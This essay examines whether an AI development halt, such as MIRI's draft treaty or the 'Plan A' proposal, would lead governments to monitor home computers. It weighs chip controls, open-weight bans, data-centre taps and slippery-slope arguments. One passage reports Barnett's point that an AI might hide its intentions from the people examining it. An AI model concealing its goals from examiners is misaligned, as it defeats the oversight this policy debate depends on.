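Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that trained AI would have to publish basic facts about their work and prove what code they were running. Critics called these rules an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replied that governments already regulate many industries this way without anyone noticing.

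He compares this to American rules for medicines that can be addictive, such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but most people never notice. The system can be very annoying for doctors and patients, who face extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of computing power is falling by 30 percent a year. His rough guess is that the chip industry, which is now about averagely regulated, would become more heavily regulated than 95 percent of American industries.

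Alexander separates the direct harm of a rule from the harm done by enforcing it. When the American government banned cocaine, people who enjoyed the drug lost access to it, but enforcement also led to no-knock raids, street searches and powerful Mexican cartels. He sees no reason why inspecting a few large chip companies would have such effects.

This is convincing as long as only large companies own dangerous amounts of hardware, but his examples are less reassuring about what would happen later. Pharmacies must record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can search, so even this system keeps records on individuals, because they buy the product. Police raided homes for cocaine because people could keep an illegal amount there. If one graphics card could train a dangerous AI, enforcing a limit would be more like enforcing the cocaine ban than inspecting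 a Xanax factory.

Alexander also argues that people already live with more surveillance than Plan A's chip rules would add. In January 2026, he says, the Trump administration made chipmakers check their customers' identities and send chips to outside laboratories for testing, and hardly anyone objected. Banks know where their customers shop, even for small purchases like a sandwich. In February, after a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT.

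One reader answered that existing surveillance is also bad. That is fair, since a person can oppose bank monitoring and Plan A for the same reason. But Alexander's examples count against critics who accepted similar rules in January and now say that checking chip buyers would end human freedom. The examples are less relevant to monitoring home computers, because a bank's record of a purchase doesn't show what the buyer does with the item. Someone who doesn't want OpenAI's staff to read their conversations can also run an open-weight model at home, but Plan A would gradually make that option less useful.

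He also argues that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan soon, and that even in the scenario they wait until 2028 or 2029, when the danger is much clearer. This partly answers Ramez Naam, who wanted better evidence before accepting such restrictions. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the restrictions would be wrong even if the danger were real.

### Whether a chip can be unable to train AI

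Several of Alexander's readers doubted that manufacturers could build a chip that runs games but cannot train AI. Both rely on much the same arithmetic, and a chip that could not multiply would be useless. A chip that blocked multiplication only for AI would have to detect what its owner was doing, and one reader thought this would amount to a surveillance device inside the computer.

Other readers replied that consumer chips don't have to block anything if they are bad at training AI. Data-centre chips have special circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and much faster memory and connections than a game needs. Consumer chips without these features could still train AI, but slowly. One reader thought this would make training about ten times as expensive. Governments often set somewhat arbitrary limits like this, such as how much dirt food may contain.

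The distinction between consumer and data-centre chips is already unclear. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* describes some gaming cards, which American export controls largely exempt, as potential substitutes for data-centre chips. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to design chips just below the legal limit, so officials might have to tighten it repeatedly.

Even a clear line would work only for a time. Suppose the redesign made training ten times as expensive. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would cancel the effect in 2.1 years. At six times a year, this would take 1.3 years, and at 1.1 times, about 24 years. The redesign, like MIRI's limits, therefore helps for long only if training methods improve slowly.

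A chip could instead recognise AI training and slow it down. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 with gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at about half speed. Miners had found ways around the limit by the following year. A lock built into the chip might be harder to break, but people would have a stronger reason to try.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another possibility, hardware that could limit how many AI chips an owner can link together. Such a limit would not interfere with any calculation on a single machine, so it avoids the objection about ordinary arithmetic. It would be useful while dangerous training takes thousands of chips, particularly if they need fast direct connections. It would do less against home computers that train together by exchanging occasional updates over the internet,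 and nothing against training on a single computer.

### Losing an unrestricted computer

Some readers objected to restricted chips even if they worked as intended. One of them owns a powerful home workstation, uses the free operating system Linux and avoids Nvidia's cards because of the mining limit. He feared being able to buy only machines whose manufacturers decide what he may do with them more than he feared the government confiscating his computer. Another reader said he would rather go back to hardware from ten or twenty years ago than have a modern chip with some functions deliberately disabled.

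That preference shows why the choice between the plan's two measures matters. A production cap makes unrestricted computers more expensive but leaves their owners in control, while redesigned chips keep computers cheap but can take some of that control away. If governments used both, people could choose between a cheap restricted machine and an expensive unrestricted one. This would come close to meeting Nick Tarleton's condition that unrestricted general-purpose processors remain readily available, unless permits were so expensive that mainly people with money were free to run any program.

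How much control owners would lose also depends on how the chips are redesigned. A chip without special circuits for AI could still run any program. A chip that ran only approved software would restrict its owner much more. Alexander's summary of the plan mentions only chips that cannot train AI, which could mean either kind. So even if nobody needed a licence for a laptop, as he promises, owners might not be free to choose what software they run.

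One commenter argued that if superintelligence endangers everybody, the preferences of a few hobbyists should not decide the policy. That may be right, but the workstation owner was also worried about who controls AI. He liked most of Plan A and wanted governments to keep the most powerful machines well ahead of home computers, so that the limit on what individuals may own could rise over time to include what is now restricted. His idea would work only while governments or companies kept improving AI that could defend against what people made at home, and they would stop improving it during a pause.

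### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would affect home users more directly through its ban on new open-weight models. From 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training them. People could keep the models they already had, and officials would not search computers for illegal copies.

Plan A proposes the ban partly because criminals can remove the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. Alexander adds that companies may stop releasing such models anyway. He estimates that training the best open models costs more than $100 million today, and doubts that anyone would give away a model that cost $10 billion. Instead of open models, the plan would make companies publish their research, so that others with enough computing power could build similar AIs. Plan A predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies in three to six countries, each with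 at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

Alexander accepts that the ban would really reduce freedom, and worries that a government might adopt it without requiring companies to publish their research. But he says it has nothing to do with surveillance, since people would lack new open models only because companies had stopped making them. Governments would indeed enforce the ban without surveillance, but anyone who wanted an up-to-date AI would have to send their questions to a data centre that governments could inspect.

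The main privacy objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the plan would put optical taps on data-centre connections, which would let governments read the traffic in unencrypted form. Plan A predicts that nearly everyone will rely on AI for business, engineering and politics. A government with access to AI traffic could therefore learn about almost everything people do, much as if it could open every file on their computers.

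Plan A promises some users "zero data retention", meaning the company running the AI does not store their conversations. The critic lists three worldwide caps on the computing power available under different rules.

| Rule for users' data | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the combined caps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| A weaker, "probabilistic" version | 100 million | 0.1% |
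| No such promise | 100 billion | 99.9% |

By MIRI's ratio, the first cap, which covers the whole world, equals 300,000 to one million home computers. The critic adds that only comparatively weak AIs could run under that rule. Alexander cites the plan's promise of zero data retention as the best hope of ending the monitoring of chatbot conversations, but with caps this low, the promise would not cover most AI use.

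The critic also doubts that governments would keep the promise, because the plan includes detailed arrangements to stop the United States or China from secretly training AI but nothing comparable to make either of them protect privacy. A government could drop the privacy rules and leave the rest of the deal intact.

In the discussion, one commenter replied that the American government can already reach most conversations with AI, and that few people run models at home. The critic answered that open models also let medium-sized companies keep data on their own servers and small firms offer private AI to customers. The critic added that even people who never use these services benefit from them, as they do from strong encryption, because they can switch if they come to need privacy, and because the authorities can't assume that everyone who wants privacy is a criminal.

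### The reply that other plans would be worse

One of the plan's authors answered the critic by comparing Plan A with its alternatives. Plan D is the present race between companies, and Plans B and C are intermediate proposals. The author argued that under all three, fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it, making it easier for governments and companies to abuse their power. The author said only Plan S, a nearly complete pause, could "seriously claim to be less scary" in terms of surveillance.

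One of Plan A's authors thinks a near-total stop might mean less surveillance, although critics often assume that a stricter limit on AI means more. If nobody built AIs that people relied on for everything, governments could not learn about everyone's life by watching AI traffic. A stop would reduce privacy in other ways, such as through the monitoring of researchers, and if it lasted long enough, it would still face the problem of home computers.

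The author also wrote that Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with zero data retention for many more users. Another commenter thought that without the ban, terrorists would use open models to create pandemics. The author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought the stronger defences against disease that governments build in the scenario's early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

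This concession is important because it means the plan may not require the worst harms to privacy. A government that wanted to protect privacy could keep the chip controls and drop the ban. But people could then download more capable models and modify them at home, and governments could not stop them without monitoring personal computers. The ban therefore limits private AI use but also reduces the pressure to monitor homes.

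A third commenter made the more basic objection that governments carrying out a plan that spreads power widely would always have a reason to prefer a similar plan that gives them more. China might agree to Plan A, but it would have no reason to insist on zero data retention. The author admitted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of every other proposal. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a plan with equally weak protections, but it doesn't justify leaving the protections weak.

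### Krier's objections about state power

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind argued that Plan A puts too much weight on the danger from companies and too little on the danger from states. In his view, the worst abuses in history came more often from governments than from commerce. He said the plan contained little about how governments might abuse the network taps or the power to shut down 90 percent of the computing used for training. The plan's inspections are meant to catch countries that break the deal, so they don't protect citizens from a government that keeps it. Krier also objected that moving power from companies to officials only changes who holds it.

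*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier and replies that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block its models. It argues that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could also see what the American government can see today. Everyone could read the code used to train the most important AIs and check the evidence regulators relied on when they banned a method.

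This answers Krier better on AI companies than on private users. Publishing a company's training code makes it harder for the company or a president to build an AI that secretly serves them. But letting a foreign government read a user's conversations as well would add another possible spy without protecting the user. A commenter on the earlier critique also pointed out that officials who want someone's conversations today need a good reason to demand them from a company, or must lie about having one, whereas a tap would give them direct access. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, that access makes people less free even if nobody ever uses it.

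Krier doubted that openness would restrain every government, and asked whether Plan A's authors knew how the Chinese state works. He also mocked an appendix for suggesting that courts might serve as a "backstop" when regulators do a bad job, since courts already review what regulators do. He did identify a real gap, because published evidence can show that a regulator has made a mistake, but somebody still needs the power to overrule the regulator.

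Krier also thought it misleading for the authors to say that Plan A was closer to requiring open-source AI than to banning it, when they wanted to ban open weights. The authors replied that the main benefit of open-source software is that users can check what it does, and that training code and data are easier to check than the billions of numbers in a finished model. But one of them later conceded in the comments that this was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would stay in a database that the public could not read. The reply also leaves out privacy. Even if people could read all of an AI's training code, they would still have to send their medical questions to someone else's computer.

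In the same discussion, one of the authors accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to handle it badly. He defended the production caps as the most libertarian form of regulation available, because companies could trade permits without an official deciding who gets a chip. That is a reasonable defence of the manufacturing rules, but the taps are harder to defend this way because trading permits would not limit what officials could read.

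## Whether accepting a halt now commits a state to monitoring homes later

MIRI hopes to keep home computers harmless by restricting research, while Plan A would restrict hardware. Because either approach could fail, critics conclude that governments should reject a halt now. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how a halt would lead to home monitoring. The halt's purpose might logically require monitoring, the institutions created for the halt might make it politically likely, or the halt might only make it possible.

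### Whether the halt's purpose requires home monitoring

A government that vowed to do whatever it took to prevent superintelligence would have to monitor homes if nothing else worked. MIRI sometimes comes close to such a vow. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Anyone who takes both statements literally will find it hard to explain why enforcement should exclude homes.

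But Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the agreement for as long as necessary "may not be practical". They say leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government can want something and still reject some ways of achieving it because it has other goals. Most governments want fewer road deaths, for example, but none has set a speed limit of ten miles an hour. The logical claim therefore holds only for people who put preventing superintelligence above everything else, and only if the monitoring would work.

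A halt would make home monitoring possible, but that alone is not enough reason to reject it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh notes that creating a police force can lead to a police state, and in some places has. Countries have police forces anyway, because the risk is worth taking. The objection depends on how much more likely a halt would make home monitoring. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that "more likely" need not mean very likely, let alone inevitable. The fifth premise therefore depends on politics.

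### How one law makes another easier to pass

Volokh's main example is a gun register that leads to confiscation. People obviously could draw a line between the two, so he asks whether other voters and judges would. With a register, police know which houses to visit, which makes confiscation easier. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says nobody can be sure that registration helped to cause it.

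MIRI's draft might unintentionally create a similar record. Governments would try to track sales of chips above one H100-equivalent. If gaming cards kept getting 30 percent faster each year, the successor to a card with 0.2 H100-equivalents of computing power today would pass that threshold in about six years. Sellers would then be reporting gamers' purchases under the same rule. Governments could avoid this by exempting consumer cards or by stopping chips from improving, which the draft would partly do.

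Another of Volokh's examples shows how much cost matters. A city is considering street cameras. A fifth of voters oppose them, a fifth want only simple cameras, and 60 percent would like face recognition and permanent recordings too. But 30 percent of each system's supporters think it costs too much, so simple cameras would get 56 percent of the vote and the full system only 42 percent. Once the city has paid for the simple cameras, the upgrade costs almost nothing, and 60 percent support it.

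If a new law needs about 55 percent support, as Volokh assumes, the upgrade passes only if its cost deters no more than about 8 percent of the people who want it. Home monitoring would probably cost too much to meet that condition, because even after a halt on data centres, governments would still have to put trusted hardware in hundreds of millions of machines and send people to check it for tampering. The halt would mainly reduce the cost of developing the know-how, since engineers would already have spent years improving sealed chips and training detectors.

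A register can also remove a legal obstacle to searching homes. If lawmakers ban guns after owners have registered them, a judge may accept the register as grounds for searching an owner's house. A record of who bought a graphics card would give police no such grounds while the card was legal, but it might if the government later recalled every card that could train AI.

### When people want a law enforced because it exists

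Volokh also imagines voters choosing between no ban on marijuana, a lightly enforced ban and a harshly enforced one.

| Voters' order of preference | Share | Vote for a light ban over none? | Later vote for harsh enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, light, harsh | 10% | No | No |
| None, harsh, light | 20% | No | Yes |
| Light, none, harsh | 20% | Yes | No |
| Light, harsh, none | 10% | Yes | No |
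| Harsh, none, light | 10% | No | Yes |
| Harsh, light, none | 30% | Yes | Yes |

If voters chose directly between a harsh ban and no ban, the harsh ban would get 50 percent and fail. But a light ban passes with 60 percent, and harsh enforcement then passes with 60 percent too. The voters in the second row never wanted a ban, but they like a widely ignored law even less, so they support harsh enforcement once a ban is in place. Former president William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition partly because it would be hard to enforce, but once it was law he supported harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps.

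This mechanism should worry halt advocates most. As the training threshold fell, some training at home would become illegal before anyone was monitoring it. People who had been lukewarm about the halt might still object to hobbyists openly breaking the law. They would have a better reason than Taft had, since one violation could be catastrophic.

But in Volokh's example, 40 percent of voters want harsh enforcement from the start. Hardly anyone in the AI debate ranks home monitoring first. If the voters in the last row preferred a halt that left homes alone, only 30 percent would vote for monitoring. Fear could quickly increase support for monitoring, but irritation could reduce it. Widespread lawbreaking eventually persuaded many Americans to repeal Prohibition, and Scott Alexander expects the public to abandon an AI ban once it interferes with laptops.

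### Chips designed to stay just under the limit

Regulation might also spread to home computers because of how manufacturers respond to it. If they kept designing chips just under the legal limit, officials might widen the definition of a regulated chip until it covered ordinary hardware.

Something like this happened with American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that were very fast and could exchange data quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and relied on processing power, so the new rule covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version of that card for China.

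The rule was extended to a gaming card within about a year, which supports the critics. But it restricted what companies could export, and no official monitored anyone who owned the card. Pressure to widen a definition leads to monitoring only if regulators already monitor the chips it covers. Under MIRI's draft, regulators would monitor those chips, at least in large clusters.

An exemption for consumer hardware might also be hard to administer. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, part of Volokh's serialisation of his article on The Volokh Conspiracy, says that a compromise can fail for this reason. If officials had to decide whether each new chip was really for gaming, they might prefer one rule for all chips. That rule could still avoid monitoring homes if it applied only to manufacturers.

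### Changes in opinion and political power

Volokh's mechanisms include two discussed on The Volokh Conspiracy. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes how people take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound, and *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* describes laws that change the political balance. The table applies these mechanisms and three others to a halt.

| Mechanism | How it could lead to home monitoring | What could stop it |
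|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | People come to see training an AI as a privilege that the state grants | A law that gives large facilities, not computing in general, as its reason |
| Small steps | Each cut in the threshold seems minor | The last cut affects almost every household |
| Momentum | Victory makes the halt's supporters look stronger | Opponents organise too, as the right-to-compute movement has |
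| Political power | Unrestricted computers become rare, so few owners are left to object | Nearly everyone owns a computer at the start |
| Equal treatment | Companies complain that hobbyists escape the rules | People often accept stricter rules for large businesses |

If regulators cut MIRI's hardware limit to a third of its previous level each year, the small steps would take it from 16 H100-equivalents to 5.3, 1.8, 0.6 and then 0.2. The first three cuts would affect universities, companies and a few enthusiasts. The fourth, which most needs public tolerance, would also be the most noticeable because it would reach top gaming cards. In the gun example, Volokh found only the mechanisms based on financial and legal costs fairly plausible.

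He also notes that refusing the first step may lead to the same result. Without a halt, companies might release a model that makes home computers dangerous, and a frightened government might then monitor them anyway. Suppose home monitoring has a 20 percent chance of happening with a halt and a 15 percent chance without one. Rejecting the halt would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, not 20. These numbers are invented, but a critic needs both to show how much a halt adds to the risk. David Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) adds that people who are bad at keeping to distinctions will also be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones.

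### Barnett's argument that a pause would continue by default

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Barnett thinks governments would extend even a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI is safe. The AI might hide its intentions from the people examining it. He shares Belrose's worry that AI would advance too suddenly once a pause ended, and thinks this risk would make governments more reluctant to end the pause the longer it lasted. People who only wanted to protect jobs could also support extending the pause.

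Barnett's example is Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the moratorium revived an existing policy. Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, such as those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on research that makes viruses more dangerous in 2014. Restrictions on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning have lasted, but they haven't required governments to monitor homes, because people can't easily do either at home.

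A long pause therefore wouldn't lead to home monitoring on its own. Barnett's argument also depends on training becoming very cheap. He cites an estimate of the brain's computing power that implies people could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so he thinks even a ban that made hardware about ten times more expensive might gain only a decade. He tentatively concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He would still prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent.

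### How MIRI's halt would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions were met:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
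- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

Leaders could add further conditions, such as a solution to unemployment or to the concentration of power.

None of these conditions requires proof, which partly answers Barnett's objection. But a few respected dissenters could prevent a consensus, and success with today's models may be weak evidence about a superintelligence. Each extra condition would also give someone another reason to wait. Barnett's prediction of a long halt therefore seems right about MIRI's version, which Scher and colleagues say might need to last decades.

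The thresholds could change much faster than the halt could end, because the head of the technical body could immediately lower them for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. A lower threshold would outlaw more training without giving anyone the power to look for it in homes. In the United States, officials would need new legislation to get that power, and the courts might block it. The power to change thresholds therefore doesn't commit a state to home monitoring, but it could quickly create a law that many people break, which would lead to demands for stricter enforcement.

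### Two surveillance powers that lapsed

Governments sometimes give up surveillance powers, though critics of a halt often assume they never do. Congress gave two important American surveillance powers expiry dates, and both have now lapsed.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, expanded the government's access to business records. It was temporary, but Congress renewed it several times (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress later let the power lapse for a day, then restored it with new limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

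It expired on 15 March 2020. EFF explains that the House had voted to extend it for three more years, but the two chambers never passed the same bill. The government could still use the power for investigations that had begun before it expired. The Justice Department confirmed that the intelligence court had granted some orders on that basis, and said the FBI might get similar records through subpoenas or other legal tools.

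Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies and later search them for messages involving Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center as saying that agencies had taken a temporary counterterrorism power and applied it to drugs and cybersecurity.

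In 2026 lawmakers disagreed about whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 to 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill. The law lapsed on 12 June. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection still continued because existing court orders last until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that by early December the government was asking Congress to restore the law.

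Each power lasted about 18 years, and some surveillance continued after each lapse. The cases don't support the claim that such powers never end, but they give little reason to expect a quick end. Two cases are too few to show how often such powers lapse. Even if only 30 percent of surveillance powers ever lapsed, two chosen at random would both lapse 9 percent of the time. These two are also not a random sample, since both come from one democracy and had expiry dates, which many powers lack.

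The expiry dates seem to have mattered a great deal. Both powers lapsed because Congress failed to agree on extending them, not because it voted to abolish them. MIRI's halt has no end date, so disagreement would usually leave its powers in place.

### The choices once home computers become dangerous

Governments would have to decide what to do well before a hobbyist could train a superintelligence. By the time one gaming card could train one in a year, 16 H100s could do it in under five days. The same training would use about a minute of the computing power of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, though in practice it would take longer. Small hidden clusters would therefore threaten the agreement years before home computers did, which would give governments some warning.

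States could end the halt. This would avoid monitoring homes, but companies with large data centres would suddenly be free to train AIs far beyond the forbidden level. It would be safer to resume development earlier, through the supervised project that MIRI suggests, than to wait until the agreement was already failing.

Governments could instead monitor homes, but with a detector as unreliable as today's they would probably still miss someone.

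Further restrictions on hardware would protect privacy better, but they could take some control away from owners, and manufacturers would need to start long before the deadline.

The remaining option is to rely on what safety researchers learn during the halt. If they find a way to build superintelligence safely, governments could let a careful project do so. That alone wouldn't stop a careless person from training an unsafe AI at home, so the safe superintelligence would also have to protect people from unsafe ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can always keep up with attacks, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much easier to use than to stop.

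A government would therefore have to choose between ending the halt and monitoring homes only if both the research and the hardware had failed. If each has a one-in-two chance of failing, independently of the other, and the government then has a one-in-two chance of choosing to monitor, the overall chance of monitoring is 12.5 percent. The true figure could be much higher, since a government that neglected one solution might well neglect the other, but accepting a halt would still be far from a commitment to monitor homes.

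### Whether a ban on home monitoring would last

When the halt begins, governments could try to reassure critics by banning home monitoring. Volokh thinks legal protections of this kind can make modest laws easier to pass. If a constitution firmly protected gun ownership, for example, gun owners would have less reason to fear a register.

An ordinary law against home monitoring would be a weak promise, because a later legislature could repeal it. Volokh thinks such a promise may still have some moral or political influence. A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, but also much harder to pass. The treaty could forbid its officials from demanding home monitoring, though this would not necessarily stop a government from monitoring its own citizens. In China, no independent court could enforce any of these promises against the leadership.

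Practical obstacles might be more credible. Volokh mentions that a city could buy street cameras that don't work with face recognition, which would make it expensive to add later. Governments could similarly keep reporting hardware out of consumer cards and refuse to record who buys them. A later government could reverse these decisions too, but replacing people's computers would take years.

Congress could also make the halt expire automatically when the hardware limit fell to, say, 4 H100-equivalents, unless legislators voted to continue it. The limit would then take about 2.7 years to reach a gaming card if progress were threefold a year, or more than 11 years if a research ban slowed progress to 1.3-fold. Deadlock in Congress would end the halt, as it ended Section 215. But this means an unrelated quarrel could end the halt before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

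All these protections would work better against gradual expansion than in an emergency. If leaders believed that someone at home might be about to kill everyone, they would probably repeal a ban on monitoring or ignore it. But such an emergency could also occur without a halt, and a country that had never debated monitoring homes would have neither a ban nor hardware designed to make monitoring difficult.
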